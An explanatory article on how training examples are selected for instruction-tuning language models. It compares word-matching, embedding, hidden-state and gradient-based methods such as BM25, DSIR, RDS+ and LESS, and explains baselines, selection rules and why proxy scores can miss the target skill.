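# Choosing training examples for fine-tuning language models: similarity, quality and diversity, and why they can miss the target skill

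## What it means to select fine-tuning data

A large language model first learns from a very large amount of general text by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that adapts the model to some use. In supervised fine-tuning on instructions, often called instruction tuning, each training example pairs an instruction, such as a question or a request for code, with a response the model should learn to give. Selecting fine-tuning data means deciding which pairs to train on when far more exist than anyone wants to use.

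Write a pair as $z = (x, y)$, with instruction $x$ and response $y$. Training lowers the model's loss on the response, given the instruction:

$$\ell(\theta; z) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response. The loss is small when the model gives the response high probability. The sum covers only the response tokens, and the instruction tokens serve as context. Each example also has a gradient, which determines the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce its loss. Training consists of many small steps based on these gradients.

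### The candidate pool

The candidate pool is the full collection of pairs from which a developer chooses. Most pools come from merging existing datasets, such as older language benchmarks rewritten as instructions, answers written by volunteers, and answers generated by stronger models. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt two pools from the sources behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, a family of openly documented instruction-tuned models, without the trimming the models' developers had done. The Tülu 2 pool holds 5.8 million pairs. About 71% of them come from Open Orca, in which GPT models answer older benchmark questions, while LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen pairs, supplies 1,030. A uniform random sample of 10,000 pairs would contain roughly 7,000 from Open Orca and two from LIMA. The developers of Tülu 2 had in effect selected by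 hand. They cut Open Orca to under 30,000 pairs, kept nearly all of LIMA, and trained on 326,153 pairs in total.

Pools are redundant as well as lopsided. Deleting exact duplicates, as Ivison and colleagues did, leaves pairs that teach the same thing in different words. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on growing shares of three multiple-choice datasets. With most selection methods, accuracy stopped rising at or before half the data. Each dataset covers a single kind of question, so the redundancy doesn't come only from merging many sources.

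One reason to select data is to save computing time. Ivison and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on one H100 graphics processor to train on 10,000 examples, and 62 hours on eight of them to train on 2.5 million. The other reason is that more data can make a model worse at a particular job. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier finding that models trained on a mixture of instruction datasets did worse than models trained on part of it. *Take the essence and discard the dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines the task as choosing a subset that lets the model outperform one trained on all the data.

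### The problem and why nobody solves it directly

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the pool and $B$ the budget, the number of examples to select. Let $\theta_{\mathcal{S}}$ be the parameters that result from training on a subset $\mathcal{S}$, and $P_{\mathcal{T}}$ the distribution of examples of the target task $\mathcal{T}$. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write the ideal choice as

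$$\mathcal{S}^* = \arg\min \left\{ L(\mathcal{S}) : \mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |\mathcal{S}| = B \right\}, \qquad \text{where } L(\mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\mathcal{T}}}\left[\ell(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}; z)\right]$$

The goal is to find the subset of size $B$ whose trained model has the lowest expected loss on the target task. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) sets the same goal for a subset of limited size.

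Nobody can compute that expectation, because the developer does not have the whole distribution of future questions. What the developer may have is a query set $\mathcal{Q}$, a few examples $q_1, \dots, q_M$ of the target task that the selection method is allowed to use. The objective then becomes

$$\hat{\mathcal{S}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |\mathcal{S}| = B} \ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}; q_j)$$

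The average on the right is the query loss. It is easy to measure for one trained model, but comparing every possible subset is impractical. A pool of 200,000 pairs has about $10^{17{,}240}$ subsets of size 10,000, and each one needs its own training run. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) classes the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

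Even measuring the value of each example in an existing dataset takes a lot of compute. Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples and tests each one's value by removing them one at a time and retraining. At half an hour per run, this would take 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months on one processor. The results would also hold only for that particular set, because an example's value depends on the other examples in it. For instance, a second copy of an excellent example adds little to the first.

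Every practical method therefore uses a proxy score, a number that takes little compute and should be high for useful examples. Often the method first turns each example into a vector, its representation, and compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A selection rule then uses the scores or similarities to choose a subset. The simplest rule takes the $B$ examples with the highest scores, treating each example independently. Nayak and colleagues insist on separating the representation from the selection rule, because published methods often change both at once, which makes it unclear which change helped.

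The proxy score stands in for the query loss, which stands in for the loss on the real task. That loss is itself a proxy for what the user wants, which is usually correct answers. Xia and colleagues warn that after instruction tuning, a lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy, partly because many tasks require the model to write long responses.

### With a target and without one

Some methods score the pool by itself, while others also need a query set. General selection has no stated target and aims to produce a better all-round assistant. One widely used score for this is instruction-following difficulty (IFD), the loss on an answer given its instruction divided by the loss on the answer alone. A high value means that the instruction did little to make the answer predictable. *MIG* (2025), another general method, balances the quality of individual examples against the variety of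 the whole subset. Work on general selection leaves $P_{\mathcal{T}}$ undefined and uses a set of benchmarks in its place to evaluate the results.

Targeted selection begins with a query set, a handful of examples of the capability a model should acquire. Xia and colleagues called this setting "targeted instruction tuning" and asked which parts of a large general collection would help a model acquire that capability. When they trained on the handful of examples alone, performance dropped drastically.

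Six benchmarks recur in this literature, and work on targeted selection usually draws both the query set and the test set from them. The counts below are for the splits that Ivison and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Form of the answer | Query examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics | A letter | 285 | 14,042 |
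| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems in arithmetic | Worked steps ending in a number | 8 | 1,319 |
| BBH | Solve 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle chosen for their difficulty | Worked steps and a short answer | 81 | 6,511 |
| TyDiQA | Find the answer to a question in a given passage, across nine languages | A few words from the passage | 9 | 5,077 |
| HumanEval (also "Codex") | Complete a Python function from its description | Working code | 16 | 148 |
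| AlpacaEval | Respond to open-ended requests | Free text, graded by a GPT model | 50 | 755 |

The query sets are tiny. For TyDiQA, nine examples guide the selection from millions of candidates. The benchmarks are also getting old, as is Llama 2, the 2023 model family used to produce much of the evidence. Nayak and colleagues left MMLU out of their main experiments because models have largely saturated it, and used its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, instead.

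Each row of the table pairs a target capability with particular surface features. The target capability is the skill that the fine-tuned model should gain. For TyDiQA, it is finding the words in a passage that answer a question. A surface feature is a property of the text that can change without changing the skill needed. Language is one example, because the task is the same whether the passage and question are in Bengali or English. Answer format and length are surface features too, as are keywords.

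Benchmarks make knowledge and answer format hard to separate. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, point out that tests of factual knowledge tend to share the multiple-choice format, so a score that tracks knowledge and one that tracks lettered answers would pick out the same examples. They also concede that training on the right format often raises benchmark results. One reason is that some grading compares strings of text. Ivison and colleagues noticed in pilot runs that models often lost marks this way for correct but wordy answers. A model that learns to be brief then scores higher without gaining any knowledge.

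### Three baselines

A score after fine-tuning means little by itself. To credit the selection method with a gain, an experimenter needs results from three other models.

Testing the base model before fine-tuning shows which abilities it already had, so that they aren't credited to the selected data. Nayak and colleagues complain that published work often omits this comparison, usually called the zero-shot baseline. When they included it, one newer model, Qwen3 4B Base, did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after training on the selected subsets. They suggest that the model had nothing useful left to learn from the pool, or that the benchmark had leaked into its pretraining text. In such a case, ranking the selection methods shows only which one lowers the score least.

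The random baseline is a model trained on the same number of examples, drawn at random from the same pool. If it does as well as the model trained on the selected subset, selection added nothing beyond the number of examples. Careful studies average the results of several draws because a single draw can be lucky. When the source datasets in the pool differ greatly in size, a study also needs to specify how it drew the random examples. Ivison and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 in two ways. Uniform draws gave an AlpacaEval score of 18.4, while draws balanced across the source datasets gave 33.2, so a selection method that scored 25 would beat the uniform baseline but not the balanced one.

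The full-pool baseline is a model trained on all the available data. Comparing against it shows whether a selected subset yields a better model, only saves computing time, or leaves out something useful. It can mislead when it is the only baseline. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) compared the full pool with a random 5% of it on five benchmarks. On average, the full pool scored 2.48 points higher than the random subset with Llama 2 7B but 1.12 points lower with Qwen3-4B-Base, so a method could beat the full pool on the Qwen model by selecting examples at random. The Qwen deficit comes entirely from TyDiQA, where the full pool scored 66.3 and the random subset 73.2. On the other four benchmarks, the full pool was about level or slightly ahead.

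Pandia and colleagues used all three baselines and kept only datasets on which fine-tuning improved on the untrained model by at least ten points. Three of the five datasets they considered met this threshold. Requiring a large improvement leaves room for differences between methods to show, but it also limits the results to tasks where the model still had a good deal to learn.

### Four views on what to choose

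A survey of the field, *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), sorts the measures for judging instruction data into quality, diversity and importance, where importance means an example's effect on the model's performance. Views on which examples to choose divide slightly differently. One view is that the best examples are those most like the target task in their text, in a model's internal vectors or in the gradients they produce. Another is that examples should be ranked by quality or difficulty, on the theory that a model learns little from poor answers or from what it can already do. A third view, found in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) and elsewhere, is that the subset has to be judged as a whole, since a thousand excellent examples of one skill don't teach the others. The fourth is that random sampling is hard to beat, because it takes almost no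 computation and keeps roughly the proportions of the pool, so it covers what the pool covers.

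## The case for choosing data that resembles the target text

The simplest argument for choosing data that resembles the target text is that a model fine-tuned on examples similar to the test should do well on the test. This has some support from ordinary machine learning, where models tend to make their smallest errors on inputs distributed like their training data. By this reasoning, a developer who wants a model to solve word problems should search the candidate pool for text that reads like word problems. The search also takes little compute, because comparing texts requires no training runs and the simplest methods don't need a neural network.

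Much of the early evidence comes from pretraining. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) used eight classification datasets, covering scientific papers, news and reviews. For each dataset, they selected 25 million passages from a web-scale collection with word statistics similar to those of the dataset's unlabelled inputs. They continued pretraining the language model RoBERTa on these passages, then fine-tuned it on the dataset. The average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 83.8, against 82.6 with random passages and 83.5 with text that experts had collected for each field. Across eight selection methods, average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 with how much closer the selected passages were to the target's word statistics than random passages were. Using passages selected for a different dataset lowered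 F1 by 6% on average in the worst pairings.

Choosing data that resembles the target is harder in instruction tuning. Xie and colleagues could describe each target with a whole dataset of inputs instead of a handful of queries. They also selected millions of passages, so a few thousand poor choices would hardly have mattered.

### Comparing words

BM25 is a ranking formula from the 1990s that search engines still use. It treats the target example as a search query and each candidate as a document, and adds up a score for every query word that the candidate contains. *Large-scale Evaluation of Transformer-based Article Encoders on the Task of Citation Recommendation* (2022) gives the usual form. For a query $q$ and a candidate $z$,

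$$\text{BM25}(q, z) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t, z)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t, z) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{\text{len}(z)}{\text{avglen}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(t) = \ln\left(\frac{N - n(t) + 0.5}{n(t) + 0.5} + 1\right)$$

Here $f(t, z)$ is how many times the word $t$ occurs in the candidate $z$, $N$ is the number of candidates, and $n(t)$ is how many of them contain $t$. The inverse document frequency (IDF) factor gives rare words more weight. In a pool of 200,000 pairs, a word found in 40 pairs has an IDF of 8.5, and one found in 50,000 has an IDF of 1.4.

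The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and a candidate of average length, one occurrence of a word counts 1.0, two count 1.43 and ten count 2.17, and the total never exceeds 2.5. The parameter $b$ sets how strongly the formula discounts long candidates, which would otherwise tend to score higher because they contain more words. This kind of word matching needs no training and works in many languages, according to *BM25S* (2024), a paper on a fast implementation.

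Its weakness shows up in a small example. Suppose the target is this problem:

> A baker has 24 muffins and sells 3/4 of them in the morning. How many are left?

The pool contains two candidates:

- **Candidate A:** Write a cheerful advert for a baker who sells muffins in the morning.
- **Candidate B:** A tank holds 80 litres and 3/5 drains out. How much water remains?

Without function words such as "a", "of" and "how", the target has eight words: baker, 24, muffins, sells, 3/4, morning, many and left. Candidate A contains four of them, an overlap of 0.5, while candidate B contains none. Yet only B requires the same arithmetic as the target, finding the fraction that remains and multiplying by it (24 × 1/4 = 6 muffins, 80 × 2/5 = 32 litres). BM25 would widen the gap, because "baker" and "muffins" are rare words with high IDF, while the words B shares with the target, such as "and" and "how",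 add almost nothing to its score.

Xia and colleagues ranked 270,000 instruction pairs with BM25 and trained Llama 2 7B on the top 5%. The model beat the random baseline by about one point on MMLU and BBH and tied with it on TyDiQA.

Xie and colleagues proposed DSIR (Data Selection with Importance Resampling), a three-step method that compares each candidate with the query set as a whole.

1. **Count.** List the single words and adjacent word pairs in each text. "Tank holds 80" gives "tank", "holds", "80", "tank holds" and "holds 80". Assign every item on the list to one of 10,000 numbered buckets with a hash function, and count how many items land in each bucket. Some unrelated items share a bucket, which adds a little noise but keeps the vectors short.
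2. **Weight.** Estimate how often each bucket comes up in the target text, $p_j$, and in the pool, $r_j$. A candidate with $c_j$ items in bucket $j$ then has the log weight

$$\log w(z) = \sum_{j} c_j \log \frac{p_j}{r_j}$$

3. **Resample.** Draw $B$ candidates without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights $w(z)$.

A word a hundred times as common in the target as in the pool adds 4.6 to the log weight, and a word equally common in both adds nothing. Drawing at random, instead of taking the top $B$, keeps the selection from being limited to the few most typical texts. The method is also fast. Xie and colleagues selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores.

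With only the muffin problem as its target, DSIR would also give more weight to the advert than to the tank problem, because the advert shares the word pairs "a baker", "in the" and "the morning" with the muffin problem. A larger target sample could correct this. Across several hundred word problems, bakers appear once or twice, while "how many", "how much" and numbers appear throughout, so the weights would start to favour the tank problem.

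Fine-tuning query sets are rarely that large. If each of GSM8K's eight query examples had 200 words, together they would contain about 3,200 words and word pairs, leaving at least two thirds of the 10,000 buckets empty. Unless the estimates are smoothed, a candidate gets a weight of zero if even one of its words or word pairs falls in an empty bucket.

Length causes a second problem. The log weight is a sum over every item in the text, and for typical pool text the average term is negative (it equals minus the divergence between the pool's word distribution and the target's). Longer candidates therefore tend to score lower whatever their content. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes this bias toward short documents and tests a variant that averages the terms instead of summing them. The effect would have mattered less in Xie and colleagues' experiments, where every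 selected example had 256 tokens, than in an instruction pool, where responses may range from a single letter to a long essay.

Either problem might help explain why DSIR scored below the random baseline on all three benchmarks in Xia and colleagues' tests. On TyDiQA, the gap was eight points.

### Comparing vectors

"Left" and "remains" mean nearly the same thing in the two word problems, but a method based on word counts treats them as unrelated. Sentence embeddings address this. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector, and it is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. To select data, a developer runs every query and candidate through the model and computes the cosine similarity of each query-candidate pair. The tank problem's score can now reflect that its question is about how much remains. But the advert's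 score still reflects that it is about a baker's muffins, and nothing in the method determines which similarity should count for more.

An embedding model that does well on general tests won't necessarily select good training examples. Ivison and colleagues compared NV-Embed-v2, which then topped a public leaderboard of embedding models, with the much smaller GTR-base. They used each model to select 10,000 examples per task from 5.8 million. Over seven benchmarks, the GTR selections averaged 46.4 and the NV-Embed selections averaged 41.6, which was about half a point above balanced random sampling.

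The language model itself can also supply the vectors. Each of its layers computes one vector per token, called a hidden state. In the models discussed here, a token's hidden state depends on that token and the ones before it, but not on later ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. Representation-based data selection (RDS), as Xia and colleagues implemented it, uses just the last token's vector from the final layer.

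RDS+, which Ivison and colleagues developed, averages the final-layer vectors of all the tokens, with more weight on later ones. For a pair of $L$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, the representation is

$$e(z) = \frac{h_1 + 2h_2 + 3h_3 + \dots + L\,h_L}{1 + 2 + 3 + \dots + L}$$

With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If a pair has 200 tokens and the response takes up the second half, the response gets about 75% of the weight. Later states get more weight because they summarise more of the text, but the average doesn't depend only on the state at the final position, which is often an end-of-text marker.

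Ivison and colleagues compared the alternatives by selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of their tasks:

| Representation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Position-weighted average (RDS+) | 46.4 |
| Plain average of all tokens | 45.8 |
| Last token only | 45.4 |
| Weighted average, response only | 45.1 |
| Weighted average, instruction only | 43.2 |

They trained one model per setting, so half-point differences between averaging methods could easily be noise. The gap between the last two rows is larger and more surprising. The response alone was a better guide than the instruction alone, even though a multiple-choice response may be just one letter.

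The last-token result also conflicts with Xia and colleagues' findings. Their last-token RDS did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks, by almost six points on TyDiQA. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, the last-token version beat balanced random sampling by about three points on average. The two teams used different pools, benchmarks, training methods and rules for selecting examples from similarity scores, so the choice of vector can't explain the conflict by itself.

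RDS+ had the best average of the methods Ivison and colleagues tested. It takes more compute than counting words, since the model has to read the entire pool once. This took 87 hours of H100 time for the Tülu 3 pool of 4.8 million pairs, but the developer can store the vectors and reuse them for new targets. The model that selects the data can differ from the one being trained. Across eight trained models, subsets chosen by Llama 2 7B gave the best average, 63.0. Subsets chosen by Llama 2 70B averaged 62.4, and those chosen by the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 61.9.

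### Redundancy in the vectors

*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raw hidden states are an inefficient basis for comparison. The researchers replaced every number in the pool's vectors with +1 or −1, according to its sign. The selection hardly changed, and accuracy on GSM8K was 87.7 with the signs alone and 87.6 with the full vectors. They conclude that the vectors are highly redundant. The experiment shows that the exact magnitudes add little, but it is weaker evidence that the dimensions repeat one another, because the signs alone preserve most of the information about direction in a vector with thousands of entries.

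A related problem is that hidden states tend to point in similar directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

Whitening, an older technique for sentence embeddings, extends this correction to all dimensions. It subtracts the mean vector of the data, rotates the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and rescales each coordinate to the same variance. Shu and colleagues' method CRDS-W whitens the final hidden states and keeps only the leading coordinates. A second method, CRDS-R, shortens the vectors from several layers by multiplying each by a random matrix, then joins them into one vector of the original length.

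They tested both on Ling-mini-2.0, a model with 16 billion parameters, and a pool of two million pairs. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks and five runs.

| Training data | 70,000 pairs (3.5%) | 100,000 pairs (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| CRDS-R | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| CRDS-W | 83.96 | 83.86 |

Training on the full pool gave a score of 83.25. Whitening added about 1.5 points to a representation that otherwise did no better than random sampling on this model. However, Shu and colleagues define the task as finding the nearest neighbours of the test inputs themselves. A developer with a small, separate query set would have less information about the target and might see a smaller gain.

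### From similarities to a subset

After measuring how similar each candidate is to each query, we still need a rule for choosing which candidates to keep. Suppose there are two queries and three candidates, and we can keep only two of the candidates.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Query 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Highest similarity | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

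The doubly greedy rule scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any query, then takes the highest-scoring candidates. It picks candidates 1 and 2, which are both close to query 1, and leaves query 2 without a close match. Xia and colleagues used a version of this rule that first averages the queries within each subtask, such as one language of TyDiQA.

Round-robin cycles through the queries, selecting the remaining candidate nearest to each one. In the example, it picks candidate 1 for query 1 and then candidate 3 for query 2, which fills the budget. Every query gets an equal share of the selected examples. This protects queries that would otherwise be neglected, but it also gives a strange or badly written query as much influence as any other. With TyDiQA's nine queries and a budget of 10,000, each query accounts for about 1,100 training examples.

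When one dataset has to serve several tasks, it also helps to select the top candidates for each task in turn. Ivison and colleagues found that candidates had systematically higher similarities to GSM8K than to AlpacaEval, so GSM8K dominated the selection when they averaged scores across tasks. For RDS+, replacing the average with a round-robin over tasks raised the mean benchmark score from 47.9 to 50.9, a bigger difference than the one between the last-token and position-weighted vectors. GTR embeddings gained about as much from the change.

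Nearest-neighbour rules let one candidate collect weight from several queries. TSDS, a method that Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas published in 2024, includes two such rules. The simpler one, KNN-Uniform, assigns every query the same weight, splits it equally among the query's $K$ nearest candidates, and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. With $K = 2$ and a weight of 0.5 per query, query 1 gives 0.25 each to candidates 1 and 2, and query 2 gives 0.25 each to candidates 2 and 3. Candidate 2 ranks first with 0.5, even though it is neither query's nearest neighbour and round-robin leaves it out.

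The other rule, KNN-KDE, gives less mass to candidates in crowded regions. If the pool held ten near-copies of candidate 1, together they would get roughly the mass of one candidate instead of filling ten places.

Optimal transport turns the same idea into an optimisation problem. Imagine that each query has a pile of sand to distribute among the candidates. Moving sand to a less similar candidate incurs a larger penalty, and the solution is the plan that moves all the sand with the smallest total penalty. The standard version fixes how much each candidate must receive, so it can't show which candidates deserve more. Nayak and colleagues therefore use unbalanced transport, which adds a penalty for departing from the fixed amounts instead of forbidding it. They then keep the $B$ candidates that receive the most sand.

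Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning*, apply a transport rule to cybersecurity data, with vectors built from gradients. They fix only the amounts that the target examples send out and add an entropy term, which spreads the mass over several candidates. They argue that transport takes account of the whole target distribution and so avoids the redundancy of choosing candidates one by one. But with nothing fixed on the candidate side, the problem splits into a separate one for each query, and the answer can be written down directly. If $C_{ji}$ is the cost between query $j$ and candidate $i$, $M$ is the number of queries, each with equal mass, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the entropy term, candidate $i$ receives

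$$m_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(-C_{ji}/\varepsilon)}{\sum_k \exp(-C_{jk}/\varepsilon)}$$

This is a softened nearest-neighbour rule. It spreads the selection over the queries, but two identical candidates receive the same mass, so it cannot keep one copy and drop the other.

Nayak and colleagues chose settings close to this case, with the query side fixed and only a very weak penalty on the candidate side. In the example, with their cost scale and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula assigns over 99% of query 1's mass to candidate 1 and nearly all of query 2's to candidate 3. This gives the same subset as round-robin.

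Nayak and colleagues compared the selection rules using the same gradient-based vectors for each, training Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples from a Tülu 2 pool. Round-robin tended to do best with small training sets, while unbalanced transport and KNN-KDE did better with large ones. The doubly greedy rule trailed on three of the five benchmarks. With another pool, Dolci Instruct, no rule had a consistent advantage at any training-set size, so the ranking seems to depend on what the pool contains.

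### A formal version of the argument

Nayak and colleagues observe that all these rules try, roughly, to bring the selected subset close to the query set. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance $W$, the cost of the cheapest transport plan between two sets of points, and prove a bound on the loss on the test set $\mathcal{E}$:

$$L_{\mathcal{E}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) \le W(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{Q}) + W(\mathcal{Q}, \mathcal{E}) + L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}}) + \lambda + \text{sampling error}$$

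The first term is the distance from the selected subset to the queries, which a selection rule can reduce directly. The second is the distance from the queries to the test, which no choice of training data can change. The term $L_{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_{\mathcal{S}})$ is the error left on the training examples, and it will be large if they are noisy or contradict one another. The term $\lambda$ is small only if the pool contains some subset that would train a model to do well on the selected examples, the queries and the test at once, so choosing similar examples can't make up for a pool that lacks the target capability.

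This makes the intuition precise, but it is far from a guarantee for language models. The proof assumes a loss of the form $|y - f(x)|^q$, whereas language models train on the log probability of tokens. The number of queries it requires also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For ten-dimensional vectors and a bound that holds with 80% probability, it requires over a trillion queries, times an unspecified constant. TyDiQA has nine queries, and the hidden states have thousands of dimensions.

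The bound also doesn't specify which vectors to use. If they are word counts, the muffin advert is closer to the target than the tank problem is, so a rule that minimises the distance will choose the advert.

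## The case for choosing data by its effect on the model's gradients

Xia and colleagues judge a candidate by whether training on it would lower the model's loss on the target, rather than by whether it looks like the target. Training on the tank problem should help the model predict "24 × 1/4 = 6", because both answers need the same calculation, while training on the advert should help very little. By this measure, two texts with no words in common can be a close match. The researchers' method, LESS (Low-rank Gradient Similarity Search), estimates the effect of every candidate without a separate training run for each.

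### From the loss to a score

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta_t$ takes one training step on a candidate $z$. If the step is small, the loss on a query $q$ changes by roughly the query's gradient times the movement of the parameters:

$$\ell(\theta_{t+1}; q) - \ell(\theta_t; q) \approx \langle \nabla \ell(\theta_t; q),\ \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, or dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$, the movement is $-\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z)$. Substituting this gives

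$$\ell(\theta_t; q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}; q) \approx \eta_t \langle \nabla \ell(\theta_t; q),\ \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z) \rangle$$

The left side is the drop in the query's loss. If the inner product is positive, training on either example would change the parameters in similar ways, so training on the candidate lowers the query's loss, whereas a negative inner product means that training on the candidate raises it.

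A training run normally passes over the data several times, and each pass is an epoch. To estimate a candidate's influence over the whole run, we add up its effects, using a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) from each of the $N$ epochs:

$$\text{Inf}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \langle \nabla \ell(\theta_i; q),\ \nabla \ell(\theta_i; z) \rangle$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. The formula comes from TracIn, a 2020 method whose developers used it to find mislabelled training examples.

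### What LESS changes

Using the formula for selection is circular, because it needs checkpoints from the training run, which depends on the examples we select. LESS gets around this by first training the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and using the four resulting checkpoints. Without this warm-up, using gradients from the original Llama 2 7B, models trained on the selected data averaged 46.2 on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, about the same as with random data (46.0). With the warm-up, the average was 49.3. Warming up on the whole pool raised it to 50.5, but that requires the full training run that selection was supposed to avoid.

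The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers usually fine-tune language models with an optimiser called Adam. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. It then moves the parameters in proportion to

$$\Gamma = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and the division is entry by entry. A parameter whose gradients are always small therefore moves further than it would under plain gradient descent. LESS replaces the candidate's gradient with its Adam update $\Gamma(z, \theta_i)$, taking the running averages from the warm-up. This made a modest difference. In a test with the longer warm-up, the Adam version averaged 50.5 and the plain version 49.7, and the plain version was slightly ahead on TyDiQA.

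Length causes a bigger problem. An example's gradient is the average of the gradients of its response tokens, which partly cancel, so long responses tend to have small gradients. Take a target gradient of (1, 0) and two candidates:

| | Gradient | Dot product with target | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | (4, 4) | 4 | 0.71 |
| Long answer | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.98 |

The short answer has the higher dot product because its gradient is large, although half of the change it calls for has nothing to do with the target. The long answer points almost exactly the right way. LESS therefore uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients:

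$$\text{Inf}_{\text{Adam}}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_i; q),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

Using cosine similarity departs from the derivation. By the original formula, one step on the short answer would lower the target loss four times as much, whereas cosine similarity measures the improvement per unit of movement. Cosine similarity worked better in practice. When Xia and colleagues selected data for BBH by dot product, the examples averaged 19 tokens, against 105 for random ones, and the trained model scored 37.4, below the random baseline of 38.9. With cosine similarity, the examples averaged 101 tokens and the model scored 41.5.

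The remaining changes make the method practical by shrinking the gradients. A full gradient has one entry per parameter, or nearly seven billion for Llama 2 7B. LESS does its warm-up with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them, leaving 135 million entries. It then reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Each number is the sum of all 135 million entries, each given a random plus or minus sign. This approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, and the score depends only on those. With 1,024 numbers instead of 8,192, the average benchmark score fell by just over a point.

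Finally, LESS uses the doubly greedy rule, which gives each candidate its highest score on any subtask, such as one of MMLU's 57 subjects. A candidate that scores 0.30 on law and zero on every other subject keeps that score. Averaging over the subjects would reduce it to 0.005 and favour examples that are slightly useful for everything.

### LESS against other selectors

Xia and colleagues tested LESS on a pool of 270,000 pairs from four datasets, which contained no obvious examples of the target tasks. Each method selected 5% of the pool to train Llama 2 7B.

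| Selection method | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| RDS (last token) | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

LESS beat the best competing method by 1.7 to 3.5 points. All the scores except BM25's are averages of three runs, and the LESS runs had standard deviations of 0.7 or less, so its lead is unlikely to be luck. One weakness is that the researchers used the query set both to select data and to choose which epoch's model to test, though they report that this didn't affect the comparison between methods.

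The selected data also worked for other models. Llama 2 13B scored 57.5 on TyDiQA with examples chosen using the 7B model's gradients, 54.6 with examples chosen using its own, and 53.0 with random ones. Mistral 7B, from a different family, scored about five points higher on the same benchmark with the Llama-selected examples than with random ones. On MMLU, however, both models scored lower after training on any of the 5% subsets than before fine-tuning.

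Transfer can also fail. Data selected by three small Pythia models (an older family released for research) gave Llama 2 7B TyDiQA scores of 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data. According to the derivation, a selection should transfer if the inner products between examples' gradients are similar in the two models, but this isn't guaranteed when one model is much weaker than the other.

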